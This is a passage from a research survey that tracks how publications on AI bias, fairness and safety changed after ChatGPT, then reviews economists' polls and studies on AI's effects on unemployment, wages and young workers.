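Growth nearly stopped after 2023, though. The yearly number of bias papers rose by 8% in two years, while the total number of papers at Khanbayov and Kurban's five conferences rose by 63%. The two collections draw on different sources, so their ratio is not a true share, but bias research probably grew more slowly than AI research as a whole. The slowdown may be smaller than it looks, because following citations turns up older papers more easily than new ones.

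In *LLLMs*, Kostikova, Wang and colleagues (2025) directly measured each topic's share of papers on the limitations of large language models. They gathered about 246,000 papers from January 2022 to March 2025, mostly from arXiv, with the rest from ICLR and from leading conferences and a journal on language processing. A keyword filter left 64,110. A language model then rated how much each abstract discussed a limitation, from 0 to 5, and the team kept the 14,648 papers that scored 3 or more. On a test set, the model agreed with human raters about as well as the humans agreed with one another. The team then used an automated method to sort the papers into topics, and one paper could fall under several.

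| Topic, as a share of papers on limitations | arXiv | Conferences and journal |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and fairness | Fell from a peak near 25% to about 13% (significant) | Fell from about 17% to 10% (not significant) |
| Generalization to unfamiliar cases | Fell from about 35% to 20% (significant) | No clear trend |
| Security risks | Rose from about 9% to 11% (significant) | Rose (not significant) |
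| Alignment | Rose to about 18% (significant) | Not a separate topic |
| Combining text with images or sound | Rose from about 2% to nearly 10% (significant) | No clear trend |
| Handling long texts | No clear trend | Rose from about 2% to a peak of 10% (significant) |

The share of papers on bias fell significantly only on arXiv. This is weak evidence that it held steady elsewhere, because the share at the conferences fell almost as steeply in proportion and the sample there was only a fifth as large. The team used the Mann–Kendall test, which compares each quarter with every later one to measure how consistently the figures move in one direction. A topic whose share rises until mid-2023 and then falls will therefore rarely show a significant trend.

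Even on arXiv, research on bias declined only relative to research on other limitations. The number of papers on limitations there grew about 28-fold between 2022 and 2025, so a topic whose share halved would still have grown more than tenfold. For the conferences, Kostikova and colleagues also compared bias papers with all papers on language models, whether or not they dealt with limitations. The share on bias rose by 70% in 2023 and fell by 5% in 2024, leaving it about 60% higher than in 2022.

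### Six years of one workshop

The longest record covering both fairness and safety comes from TrustNLP, an annual workshop on trustworthy language processing. *From Interpretability to Control* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) classifies all 144 papers in the workshop's proceedings. One author and two language models independently labelled each paper from its title and abstract, and the author then settled the disagreements. Papers with more than one label appear in more than one row.

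| Topic | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness and bias | 2 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Machine ethics and safety | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Truthfulness | 0 | 0 | 6 | 5 | 14 | 13 |
| Robustness to attack | 0 | 0 | 6 | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| Explainability | 5 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 13 |
| Privacy | 1 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The workshop seems to have added other topics while continuing to cover fairness. It has included six or seven fairness papers a year since 2023, but its total grew from 8 papers in 2021 to 41 in 2026, so the share on fairness fell from 25% to 15%.

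Gupta and colleagues describe the growth in safety papers as steady, but the number stayed at two or three for four years and then tripled in 2026. Papers on truthfulness, which covers invented facts and misplaced confidence, increased much sooner after ChatGPT's release. If ChatGPT prompted the work on safety, it did so after a long delay, and later events may explain more of the 2026 rise.

The counts are small, so moving two or three papers into or out of the safety category would noticeably change its row. Safety was also the hardest label to apply. The models' agreement with the human was only about 0.5 for safety, compared with 0.89 and 0.78 for fairness, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The workshop seems fairly typical of its field, since Gupta and colleagues found a similar mix of topics in about 2,000 papers on trust from four larger language-processing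 conferences.

The number of papers on a topic can also stay steady while their focus changes. The workshop's early fairness papers mostly measured bias on its own, while later ones often studied how reducing bias affects a model's accuracy or the quality of its explanations. *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (2025) reviewed 189 papers from ten years of leading conferences and found that 82% of papers on bias never defined the term and about 80% focused on gender. A count of bias papers may therefore be a poor measure of research on other kinds of bias, such as those involving religion or disability.

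### FAccT before and after

Laufer and colleagues' study of the 224 papers from FAccT, the fairness conference, from 2018 to 2021 provides a baseline. They sorted the papers by hand and ran a topic model, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together. Topics related to fairness and machine learning dominated, but accountability became more common over the four years, so the topics of the conference's papers were already shifting before ChatGPT. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025) used a topic model on 235 articles about trustworthiness from FAccT and AIES, and found a recent increase in topics about explanation and accountability and a relative decline in those about ethics and norms.

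The best available figure for generative AI again comes from Chalkidis and Søgaard's keyword search, which covers 2022 to 2025. They estimate that about 25% of FAccT papers were on generative AI and about 15% on AI safety, with both growing. FAccT's 2025 proceedings contained 206 papers. If the 25% applies to that year, about 50 were on generative AI and 155 on everything else, compared with 174 papers on all subjects in 2022. Work on other kinds of AI may have shrunk a little, but generative AI did not replace it.

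A paper can be about both generative AI and fairness, as a study of stereotypes in chatbots would be, so a rise in generative AI papers doesn't necessarily mean fewer papers on fairness. Chalkidis and Søgaard also found more FAccT papers on false or unreliable information than on any other risk area they tracked, including discrimination and hate speech. This is surprising for a fairness conference and may partly reflect their choice of keywords.

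Conference organisers also influenced these counts. FAccT (2025) reported a record 812 submissions, up from 725 the year before, after its programme chairs broadened the topics in the call for papers. More than half of the submissions were tagged "evaluations and evaluation practices". Oxford Internet Institute's *From algorithmic fairness to LLM values* (2025) lists talks in sessions called "Evaluating Generative AI 2" and "Evaluating Generative AI 3". If the call had been narrower, some of the submitted papers might still have been written but sent to another conference.

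### How safety overtook ethics

Silva reports the largest change. The study used a language model to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, by title and abstract, into four classes: ethics, safety, reliability and explanation, and general machine learning. Safety grew from 0.5% of papers to 6.4%, or from roughly 35 papers a year to 1,290, and overtook ethics.

Part of that growth comes from Silva's definition, which counts research as safety research if it concerns aligning, interpreting or securing "highly capable systems". Few systems fitted that description in 2020. A 2020 paper on fooling an image classifier would probably have counted as reliability research, while a 2025 paper on tricking a chatbot into giving dangerous instructions would count as safety research, although both belong to much the same line of research.

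The rise is far smaller under a broader definition of safety. Chalkidis and Søgaard, who include discrimination, harmful content, malicious use and false information, found that safety grew from about 9% of papers in 2022 to about 12% in 2025. The number of papers more than tripled, from about 600 to over 2,000. Discrimination and hate speech remained one of the two largest areas. In the technical reports of seven AI developers, discrimination similarly featured from the start, while cyberattacks and weapons gained attention later. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) collected safety papers partly from a list of known laboratories and authors, so its result depends on who is on the list.

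Silva argues more broadly that safety has overshadowed research on harm to people, especially Black people. Ethics papers are about seven times as likely as safety papers to mention direct harm to society (78% against 11%), and only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mention race. Some of this gap comes from the method, because each paper could have only one main class and Silva defined ethics to include discrimination. A paper mainly about racial bias would therefore have been classed as ethics. But the definitions still allowed safety papers to mention race in passing, so they don't fully explain why so few did.

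Of the 254 papers that focused on race, 55% appeared at the three ethics conferences, which published only 2.5% of all the papers. This is good evidence that safety and ethics research deal with different harms. It is weaker evidence that one displaced the other, since safety papers can come to outnumber ethics papers while ethics papers keep increasing.

### New authors and new venues

Many of the people writing about language models are new to the subject. Movva, Balachandar and colleagues (2023), in *Topics, Authors, and Institutions in Large Language Model Research*, examined 16,979 papers on language models posted to arXiv between January 2018 and early September 2023. The share of first authors who had never before posted a paper on language processing on arXiv rose from 41% in 2022 to almost 50% in 2023. Among last authors, who are usually senior, it rose from 29% to 39%.

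Of the 2,746 newcomers who were first authors in 2023, 57% had already posted papers in another field. About half of those earlier papers were on computer vision or machine learning. Newcomers were more likely than established authors to have published on software engineering, robotics, security or social networks. The rest had no earlier paper on the site, so many were probably new to research. Newcomers tended to apply language models to problems in their own fields, while people with a background in language processing wrote more about interpreting and evaluating the models.

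Researchers arriving from other fields could greatly change the mix of topics in language model research. When a security specialist writes a first paper on attacking chatbots, the research shifts towards security even if nobody already in the field has changed their mind. This may explain part of the growth in security papers that Kostikova and colleagues found. It may also explain part of the growth in work on social effects. In arXiv's category for computers and society, the share of papers about language models rose from 0.8% before 2023 to 16% in 2023, and some of the researchers who wrote them had presumably studied the social effects of other technologies for years.

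Movva and colleagues did not ask authors what worried them, and their data stop nine months after ChatGPT's release. The influx of newcomers had begun before the release, and their proportion had been about as high in 2018, when language models were first becoming useful for many tasks.

Authors also move between conferences. Jurgens (2026), in *The Future of NLP May Not Be at NLP Conferences*, followed 4,181 established language-processing researchers. The share of their papers at the field's own venues stayed near 80% until 2020 and fell to 63% by 2025. The share at general machine learning venues rose from about 4% in 2015 to 31% in 2025. Jurgens attributes the move more to researchers' choice of venue than to changes in their topics. Citations may be one reason for that choice, since Jurgens estimates that a paper receives 75% to 118% more citations at a general venue.

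If researchers who study bias moved between venues at a different rate from their colleagues, the share of bias papers at ACL would change even if everyone kept working on the same topics. This problem affects counts that cover several venues, such as Silva's, less than counts from one conference.

### Why researchers publish on a topic

Researchers may write about a risk without thinking it the most serious, and a risk that worries many people can attract almost no papers. Chalkidis and Søgaard found only 10 papers on threats to thinking and mental health among 18,000 at leading AI conferences in 2025. Two of the 10 were about addiction and none was about deskilling, the loss of abilities that people stop practising. Yet overreliance on AI ranked fairly high among the top concerns of the experts whom Saeri and colleagues polled late that year. The two studies covered different groups of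 people, which explains some of the contrast but probably not all of it.

Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest several reasons why some risks attract more work. Companies have to comply with laws on discrimination and illegal content, and they benefit when customers trust their products. Toxic text is easy to recognise, and researchers already have datasets for studying it, so it is a less risky topic for someone who needs to publish. A slow loss of skill is much harder to measure. Universities also tend to follow industry, which has most of the money and computing power. They acknowledge that this list is based largely on their own perception, and they did not test how much each reason matters.

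Access to models can also affect what researchers study. Movva and colleagues found a shrinking share of papers on BERT, an older Google model whose inner workings anyone could examine. Many of those papers studied how models represent language internally, and the team suggests that such work may have become less common because companies keep the inner workings of models like GPT-4 hidden. Explainability papers at the TrustNLP workshop had a similar dip, falling to two in 2025 before jumping to 13 in 2026. Gupta and colleagues attribute the rebound to mechanistic interpretability, a set of methods for tracing how a model's internal parts produce its output. Researchers had probably found a new way to study explanations, since their interest is unlikely to have disappeared and returned within a year.

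## Economists polled on automation and jobs from 2014 to 2026

The University of Chicago's Clark Center, formerly the IGM Forum, regularly polls a panel of leading American economists and publishes their answers by name. These polls record what economists expect to happen, whereas counts of papers show only what researchers work on. The center asked the panel about automation or AI in 2014, 2017, 2023 and May 2026. The share agreeing that machines would substantially raise unemployment was about 43% in 2017 and 9% in 2026, so the results do not fit the claim that economists have become steadily more worried about unemployment. The two questions differed, though, so part of the fall may not reflect a change of opinion.

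### How the panel votes

In May 2026 the American panel had 45 members, all but one at nine leading universities. They are not a random sample of economists, and many work on subjects far from the labour market, such as finance or game theory. The panel's advantage is that most members stay for years. The American panel and its European counterpart together have more than 80 members, according to the Clark Center's *European Economic Experts Panel*.

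For each statement, members choose one of five answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with "uncertain" in the middle, or they record no opinion. They also rate their confidence from 1 to 10. The main results are confidence-weighted shares, in which each answer counts in proportion to that rating:

share giving an answer = confidence scores of those who gave it ÷ confidence scores of everyone who answered

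In 2017, for example, Caroline Hoxby of Stanford answered "uncertain" on the question about long-term unemployment, with a confidence of 10. Her vote counted for more than the combined votes of three colleagues who agreed with a confidence of 3 each.

A panel member who votes "uncertain" with high confidence may know enough to doubt that anyone has the answer. Hoxby voted this way in the Clark Center's *AI and Productivity Growth* poll of 2023 and explained, "I am confident that this is uncertain." Richard Thaler of Chicago Booth was uncertain in both polls with a confidence of 1, which more likely meant that he had little to go on. Both economists' votes count towards the uncertain share, but Hoxby's counts ten times as much when votes are weighted by confidence.

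### What the panel thought before ChatGPT

The Clark Center's 2014 poll, *Robots*, was mostly about the past. Of the 38 members who voted, 34 agreed that automation had not historically reduced employment in the United States, three were uncertain, and only Hilary Hoynes of Berkeley disagreed. Members were much more divided on whether information technology and automation were a central reason why median wages had stagnated, with 15 agreeing, 13 uncertain and 9 disagreeing. Several of those who did not agree pointed to other causes, such as trade, health care costs or the financial crisis.

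In 2017, the Clark Center's *Robots and Artificial Intelligence* poll asked economists whether, "holding labor market institutions and job training fixed", the spread of robots and AI was likely to leave substantially more workers in advanced countries out of a job for long periods. Sixteen members agreed, including one who strongly agreed, 12 were uncertain and 9 disagreed. The other five did not answer or had no opinion. Weighted by confidence, the shares were about 43% for agreement (85 of 196 points), 31% for uncertainty (61 points) and 26% for disagreement (50 points). Counting every voter equally gives almost the same shares, so the result was not due to a few very confident members.

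Twelve of the 16 who agreed had also agreed in 2014 that automation had not reduced employment in the past. The two answers are compatible because the 2014 question was about history, while the other was about a future in which workers get no extra help in adapting. Years before ChatGPT, then, a good part of the panel could imagine conditions under which the historical pattern would not hold.

Australian economists were much less likely to agree with essentially the same statement. In *Robots, Artificial Intelligence and the 'Future of Work'*, Borland reports that 58% disagreed, 24% were uncertain and 18% agreed. Borland puts American agreement at 38%, but that figure counts the five members who did not vote. Among those who voted, 43% agreed, 25 points more than in Australia. Borland suggests that the Americans gave more weight to the condition about institutions and training, and that the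 Australians may have been more optimistic because they had not recently been through anything like the Great Recession.

### Agreement gave way to uncertainty

The Clark Center's *AI, Jobs, and Education. What Next?* (2026) reports that 9% of the economists polled in May 2026 agreed that the use of AI over the next ten years would lead to a substantial increase in unemployment rates in advanced countries. Almost two-thirds were uncertain, 23% disagreed and 2% strongly disagreed. The table also includes the earlier votes and another from the same month. The shares for 2014 and 2017 are sums of the published confidence scores and do not always total 100% because of rounding.

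| Statement | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation has not historically reduced US employment (2014) | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| Information technology and automation are a central reason for stagnant median wages (2014) | 43% | 30% | 28% |
| Robots and AI are likely to raise long-term unemployment substantially, with institutions and training fixed (2017) | 43% | 31% | 26% |
| AI will raise unemployment rates substantially over ten years (2026) | 9% | Almost two-thirds | 25% |
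| AI will reduce the earnings potential of substantial numbers of high-skilled workers over ten years (2026) | 51% | 36% | 13% |

Between 2017 and 2026, agreement that unemployment would rise fell by 34 points, uncertainty rose by about as much, and disagreement barely changed. Members' written comments in the 2026 Clark Center poll suggest some reasons for their hesitation. Aaron Edlin of Berkeley thought it "too early to know", since past innovations had not raised unemployment but this time could be different. Eric Maskin of Harvard, who had agreed in 2017, expected many job losses but did not know how many new jobs would appear. Anil Kashyap of Chicago Booth wrote that a rise "does not seem to be happening", but had little conviction either way.

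### How much the wording explains

Most of the differences between the two statements made it easier to agree in 2017. The biggest is that the 2017 statement assumed institutions and job training would stay fixed. More displaced workers will stay unemployed if schools, employers and governments do nothing to help them learn other jobs. Larry Samuelson of Yale agreed with the 2017 statement but added that suitable institutions and retraining could greatly reduce the effect. Thaler objected to the premise and wondered why people would create tools that no one learned to use. The 2026 statement had no such condition, so members could allow for whatever adjustment they expected.

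The 2017 statement also had no time limit, so a member who expected serious unemployment in 2045 could agree with it and still reject a version limited to ten years. William Nordhaus of Yale added his own time limit, strongly disagreeing "for at least the next 20 years."

A smaller difference, from "likely" in 2017 to "will" in 2026, may matter just as much. Someone who puts the chance of a substantial rise at 60% can reasonably agree that it is likely but be uncertain that it will happen. Some who agreed in 2017 already sounded close to uncertain. Jonathan Levin of Stanford wrote, "Yes, with significant uncertainty", and Oliver Hart of Harvard thought unemployment might rise at first but perhaps not in the long term. Either could have answered differently in 2026 without changing his mind.

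However, the 2017 statement was about people who are out of work for long periods, a narrower outcome than unemployment in general, which should have made the 2026 statement easier to agree with. The meaning of "substantial" also changed. Since September 2022, it has been defined in these polls as an effect large enough to make a difference that matters for the behaviour involved, whereas in 2017 members had to decide for themselves how large that was. It is unclear how this change affected the answers.

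Nobody knows how many of the 34 points are due to the wording, because no one has polled the same economists on both versions at the same time. The wording could account for most of the change, given how hesitant some of the agreement was in 2017.

### How much turnover explains

Because the respondents are named, it is possible to check whether changes in the panel's membership affected the results. Of the 42 members in 2017, 33 were still on the panel in May 2026, and 28 people answered the unemployment question in both years. In 2017, those 28 were somewhat more likely to agree than the other respondents. Thirteen agreed, ten were uncertain and five disagreed, with total confidence scores of 65, 49 and 25. Weighted by confidence, 47% agreed.

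Turnover cannot explain the whole fall in agreement to 9%. Suppose all 28 returning members had given the same answers with the same confidence in 2026 as in 2017. Suppose also that none of the 13 people who voted on the question in 2026 but not in 2017 agreed, and that each had a confidence of 10, which would lower agreement as far as possible. Total confidence would then be 139 + 130, or 269, and agreement would be 65 out of 269, or 24%. Unless the confidence of those who agreed fell sharply, many of the returning members must have answered differently.

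Half the weight of the disagreement in 2017 came from four people who did not vote in 2026: Nordhaus, Austan Goolsbee, Emmanuel Saez and Katherine Baicker. The share disagreeing stayed at about a quarter, so other people presumably took their place. Some may have been new to the panel, and others may have agreed or been uncertain in 2017. The steady share is therefore not evidence that the same group of sceptics kept disagreeing for nine years.

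Economists who answer "uncertain" in a poll may still be concerned about AI's effect on jobs. Semafor cites a *New York Times* report that economists had mostly been sceptical about AI's effect on employment but were starting to take seriously the possibility of disruption soon. An economist in that position could naturally answer "uncertain" and also join a public warning, such as the one covered in CPA Practice Advisor's *Economists, Tech Leaders Warn AI Could Bring ‘Large-Scale Job Displacement’*, because people can think a danger is worth preparing for without expecting it.

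### Economists were already uncertain in 2023

The votes of 2017 and 2026 do not show when the panel became so uncertain, but its 2023 poll on economic growth suggests that many members were already uncertain about AI forecasts by then. Eighteen members agreed that AI use over the next ten years would substantially raise growth in income per person over the following two decades, 19 were uncertain, and only Nordhaus disagreed. Weighted by confidence, 46% agreed and 50% were uncertain. The uncertain share was 69% on whether AI would affect growth substantially more than the internet had. The 2026 result on unemployment may therefore reflect how the panel responds to AI forecasts in general.

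European economists answered a more direct question about jobs in May 2023, in a survey by the Centre for Macroeconomics and the Centre for Economic Policy Research. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Economy*, Ilzetzki and Jain (2023) report that 29 panellists gave a view on how AI would affect unemployment in high-income countries over the coming decade. Sixty-three percent expected no effect, 27% expected an increase, and two people expected a decrease. More than half lacked confidence in their answer. Andrea Ferrero of Oxford expected unemployment to rise in the short run and possibly fall in the long run, but concluded, "I'm just not sure." Some of those who expected no effect might well have chosen "uncertain" on the Clark Center's scale, so the 63% figure may overstate how reassured economists were.

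Polls of this size are only a rough guide to the profession. The *Wall Street Journal*'s June 2026 survey was even smaller, with 16 economists, so each answer counted for more than six percentage points.

### The earnings of high-skilled workers

In both 2023 and May 2026, panel members voted on the same statement, that ten years of AI use would reduce how much substantial numbers of high-skilled workers in advanced countries could earn. In 2026, 47% agreed and 4% strongly agreed. No 2023 percentages are available for comparison. Chicago Booth Review's *How Will A.I. Change the Labor Market?* gives only two individual answers about earnings from the 2023 polls of the American and European panels. Christopher Udry of Northwestern agreed, and Antoinette Schoar of MIT was uncertain.

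The members' comments are a weaker substitute. Comments are optional, and only Daron Acemoglu of MIT and Samuelson commented on earnings in both 2023 and 2026. In the 2023 Clark Center poll, Acemoglu doubted that AI would succeed at the tasks of highly skilled workers and said the evidence so far showed that it had not. In 2026 he was still uncertain, but wrote that evidence "outside of coding is scant". Samuelson wrote in 2023 that AI "may depress" the earnings of many highly skilled workers, and in 2026 that it "will decrease" the earnings potential of a substantial number of jobs. Both times he added that AI would or might create opportunities elsewhere.

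José Scheinkman of Columbia seems to have changed his view more. In 2023 he expected AI to spread more slowly than the hype suggested, and so to take longer to affect many skilled workers. In 2026 he described a drop in demand for new entrants to the labour force in many sectors affected by AI. Others kept their earlier views. Steven Kaplan of Chicago Booth had pointed out in 2023 that spreadsheets did not reduce the demand for financial analysts, and in 2026 he still expected higher productivity to increase employment over time.

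These comments suggest that a few members had come to see harm to skilled workers as less hypothetical, but they do not show that a larger share of the panel expected it. Some economists had found it plausible from the start. When the Clark Center put the same statement to its European panel in 2023, Olivier Blanchard of the Peterson Institute thought the harm likely, "in contrast to earlier GPTs", meaning general-purpose technologies such as electricity. Luis Garicano of the London School of Economics explained that earlier technologies had replaced routine skills, while AI threatened to make non-routine mental skills redundant.

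The 51% who agreed that substantial numbers of skilled workers would lose earnings potential may also have expected many others to gain. Robert Shimer of the University of Chicago, for example, agreed with the statement in 2026 but expected AI to hurt some high-skilled workers and help others. Chad Syverson of Chicago Booth noted that early research showed no sign of such losses yet.

### Wages, participation and education

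Several members who doubted that unemployment would rise expected workers to suffer in other ways. The official unemployment rate is the number of people looking for a job as a share of everyone who is working or looking. A worker who loses a job and stops looking is therefore not counted as unemployed, but does reduce labour force participation, the share of adults who are working or looking for work.

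If a town has 600 people with jobs and 30 looking for work, its unemployment rate is 4.8%. If 50 of the workers then lose their jobs to AI and all look for new ones, the rate rises to 12.7%. If all 50 give up looking, it rises only to 5.2%, although the town has lost the same number of jobs.

Erik Hurst of Chicago Booth wrote in 2026 that technologies that displace workers have historically lowered labor force participation rather than raised unemployment. James Stock of Harvard also thought lower participation was more likely than higher unemployment, though he added "but who knows". When the Clark Center polled its European panel on almost the same question, Elias Papaioannou of London Business School was unsure about unemployment but firmly believed that participation would fall. Experts also forecast participation, among other outcomes, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting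 the Economic Effects of AI*.

Shimer had made a similar argument in 2017. He disagreed that long-term unemployment would rise, and expected wages and labor force participation to fall for some workers instead. Because someone can disagree that unemployment will rise and still expect considerable harm, the 9% who agreed in 2026 are a poor measure of how many members were worried about workers.

Automation could also harm workers by lowering their pay without raising the unemployment rate. Scheinkman expected unemployment to rise in countries where wages are rigid, and wages to stagnate or fall elsewhere. Hoynes was more confident that falling wages at the lower end would increase inequality than that unemployment would rise. Richard Schmalensee of MIT thought many people could be underemployed, with jobs that offer too few hours or don't use their skills.

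The members disagree about who would lose most. David Autor of MIT thought in 2023 that AI was slightly more likely to reduce income inequality than to increase it, and Garicano pointed out that AI could help less skilled workers do what only experts could do before. Acemoglu expected less educated workers to bear most of the burden. In 2026 he described how this could happen even if AI displaced skilled people first, since they might adapt more easily and take jobs from less educated workers.

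The most widely shared expectation in May 2026 was that AI would make the returns to investing in education substantially more uncertain; 60% agreed and 9% strongly agreed. Chicago Booth Review's *Even Economists Aren’t Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market* (2026) describes the panel as "most certain that AI will create uncertainty". Students choose a subject years before they know what employers will pay for it, and that choice gets harder if AI might take over the work in the meantime. Judith Chevalier of Yale thought the problem was greatest for training in a single profession, such as law school, and had said much the same about specialised programmes in 2023.

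Schoar expected the average return to education to rise, even as differences between fields and people grew. Members had voted on the same statement in 2023, and here too the comments suggest that views changed. In 2023 Acemoglu wrote that higher education would most likely remain protected from AI. In 2026 he thought AI was creating "huge uncertainty about the labor market and jobs", even if it did not harm skilled workers. Kenneth Judd of Stanford had told students for 50 years that mathematics and computer science would give them an advantage in any field. He wrote that being smarter than other people used to be enough, but "not any more".

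Economists worried about how the gains from automation would be shared long before they had these worries about degrees. In 2017, 33 of the 37 panel members who voted agreed that robots and AI would probably create benefits large enough to compensate the workers who lost out, and nobody disagreed. But at least seven of the 33 added that they doubted those workers would be compensated. Kashyap cited America's poor record of helping workers displaced by trade. Autor meant to strongly agree that the benefits would be large enough, but wrote that the losers "almost surely won't be compensated".

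## Economists' research, forecasts and joint warning on AI and work

The Clark Center's panel grew less certain about unemployment, but the change in economists' research was clearer, at least in which workers it covered. Before ChatGPT, economists who studied automation looked mostly at factory workers and clerks. Since then they have written far more about the professions, especially about young people trying to enter them.

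### From routine work to professional work

The older research separated routine tasks, which a programmer can write as explicit rules, from non-routine ones. Computers could calculate a payroll and robots could weld, but nobody could write down all the rules for drafting a contract or diagnosing a patient, so professionals seemed fairly safe. Daron Acemoglu, who studied robots with Pascual Restrepo, says in Conversations with Tyler's *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite (Ep. 286)* (2026) that the robots of the 1990s and 2000s lowered the wages of people who did work such as welding and painting.

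Language models made this distinction less useful because they learn implicit rules from examples. In *AI and jobs* (2025), Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues compared the main measures of which occupations AI could affect and found that they converge on well-paid jobs. In rich countries, exposure is also about twice as high for women as for men (8.5% against 3.9%).

This change began before ChatGPT, which sped it up. By 2020 the economist Michael Webb had compared the wording of AI patents with descriptions of job tasks. According to *Navigating the research on AI’s impact on work* (Chanoi, 2026), his method ranked computer programmers above 94% of occupations for exposure to AI.

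### A job as a bundle of tasks

Most of this research relies on the task model, which treats a job as a bundle of tasks. Chanoi gives the example of a receptionist who greets visitors, transcribes and proofreads. Software might do all the proofreading and speed up the transcription, but it does not help with the greeting. A firm assigns each task to a worker or a machine, whichever is cheaper. As AI improves, it displaces workers from more tasks.

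Whether a firm needs fewer people after automating some tasks depends partly on how much more it sells. Suppose an accountancy firm needs 100 hours of work to prepare 100 tax returns, and AI takes over tasks that used 40 of those hours, leaving 60 for staff. Staff will work fewer hours than before unless lower prices attract enough clients to raise output to about 167 returns. The worst case for workers is what economists call "so-so automation", in which the machine is only slightly cheaper than the person. The firm still automates, but prices barely fall, so there is little extra demand to offset the lost work.

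New tasks, such as developing apps and piloting drones, can also replace lost ones. Acemoglu says 40% to 50% of the work people do in the United States is related to tasks that emerged in the post-war decades. He fears that AI companies will pursue automation much faster than they create new tasks for people, though he does not object to automation itself.

Wages can move in the opposite direction from employment. If AI takes over the simple parts of a job, the remaining work requires more expertise, so fewer people can do it and their pay may rise even as employers need fewer of them. If AI takes over the expert parts, more people can do the job and pay may fall. A translator and a bookkeeper could therefore have the same share of their work automated and fare quite differently.

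Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that the basic task model assumes full employment. In the model, displaced workers move straight into other work, possibly at lower pay, whereas real workers can spend months searching or lack the skills employers want. Economists therefore have to add these obstacles to the model before they can use it to answer the Clark Center's question about unemployment.

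### What an exposure score measures

Exposure scores apply the task model to real occupations. The most widely used come from "GPTs are GPTs" (2023), a paper by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Exposure Scores*, describe how the team built them:

1. The team took lists of each occupation's tasks from O*NET, a US government database of about 1,000 occupations.
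2. Human raters and GPT-4 judged whether access to a language model would cut the time for a task by at least half without lowering quality.
3. The team combined the ratings into a score for each occupation.

Several employment studies use a version of the score called β, which gives a task full weight if a language model alone would save enough time, and half weight if people would also need software built on the model. An occupation with 20 equally important tasks, six of which meet the standard with a model alone and eight more with added software, scores (6 + 0.5 × 8) ÷ 20, or 0.5. Computer programmers score about 0.9. The paper's best-known estimate is that 80% of American workers have at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% have at least half.

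A programmer's score of 0.9 counts both tasks that AI could do alone and tasks that it would only speed up, so it does not mean a 90% chance of losing the job. The score also leaves out what the software costs, whether the law allows its use, whether firms adopt it, and whether customers buy more when prices fall. Describing a job as a list of separate tasks leaves out much of the judgement, trust and coordination that connects them. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledged that their analysis would be largely invalid if the task breakdown misrepresented how people work.

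The scores also vary with the model or measure used. Lund and colleagues cite a replication in which three newer models applied the 2023 rules, and average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6. The scores differed most for supervisors and for jobs that mix mental and physical work. In Lichtenberg (2026), *We are driving in the fog*, the financial economist Torsten Slok compares five measures of exposure and finds that they differ most for jobs that people often call at risk, such as telemarketers, tax preparers and writers.

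Exposure scores may still have some predictive value. Lund and colleagues describe a study in which no single score predicted an occupation's unemployment risk well, but five scores combined explained about 30% of the differences between occupations. This is only a correlation, and exposed occupations differ from others in many ways besides their exposure to AI.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

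The best-known evidence that AI has already affected jobs comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, which Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford published in August 2025 and revised in August 2026. They used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms, covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. They sorted occupations into five equal groups by exposure to AI and tracked employment in each group by age.

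The first version reported a 13% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations. A later 2025 version, with data up to September, reported a 16% fall. Both estimates adjusted for shocks to each firm, so they excluded cuts that fell equally on all of a firm's staff and measured only the additional loss among young people in exposed jobs.

The 2026 revision reports 19%, using a simpler comparison. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Since 0.89 ÷ 1.10 is 0.81, employment in the exposed groups was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. The difference between the earlier 16% and the new 19% reflects both a change in employment and a change in method. By the newer method, the gap was 15% in July 2025, so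 it widened by four points in eleven months.

As a second comparison, employment among people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%. Anything that hurt these occupations as a whole, such as weak demand for software, should have hurt experienced workers too. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations still grew by about 4%, compared with 6% for the whole sample, so the records don't show widespread job losses. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. Base pay barely changed, although the records omit bonuses and shares.

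Brynjolfsson and colleagues also looked at how people use Anthropic's chatbot Claude in different occupations. Young people's employment fell where users mostly had Claude do tasks for them, but there was no similar pattern where they mostly worked alongside it. One possible reason is that AI is good at codified knowledge, the kind that textbooks and degree courses teach, and less good at knowledge that people gain through practice. New graduates have much more of the first kind. The link between how Claude is used and young people's employment is weak evidence, though, because it is not statistically significant once the economists adjust for education.

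### Could interest rates explain it?

Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), in *Looking for the Ladder*, offer a different explanation. Both are economists at Google, which has an interest in the answer, but their main argument is based on dates, which are easy to check. Almost half of the fall among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023. OpenAI did not let companies build ChatGPT into their own software until March of that year, and it launched a version with security guarantees for businesses in August. Firms across the country are unlikely to have redesigned their work around a new and unreliable chatbot in six months.

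Job advertisements in the most exposed occupations had also peaked in March and April 2022, just as the US Federal Reserve began to raise interest rates. About 38% of workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations are in information, finance and professional services, compared with under 2% in the least exposed fifth. Iscenko and Curto Millet consider these industries especially sensitive to borrowing costs.

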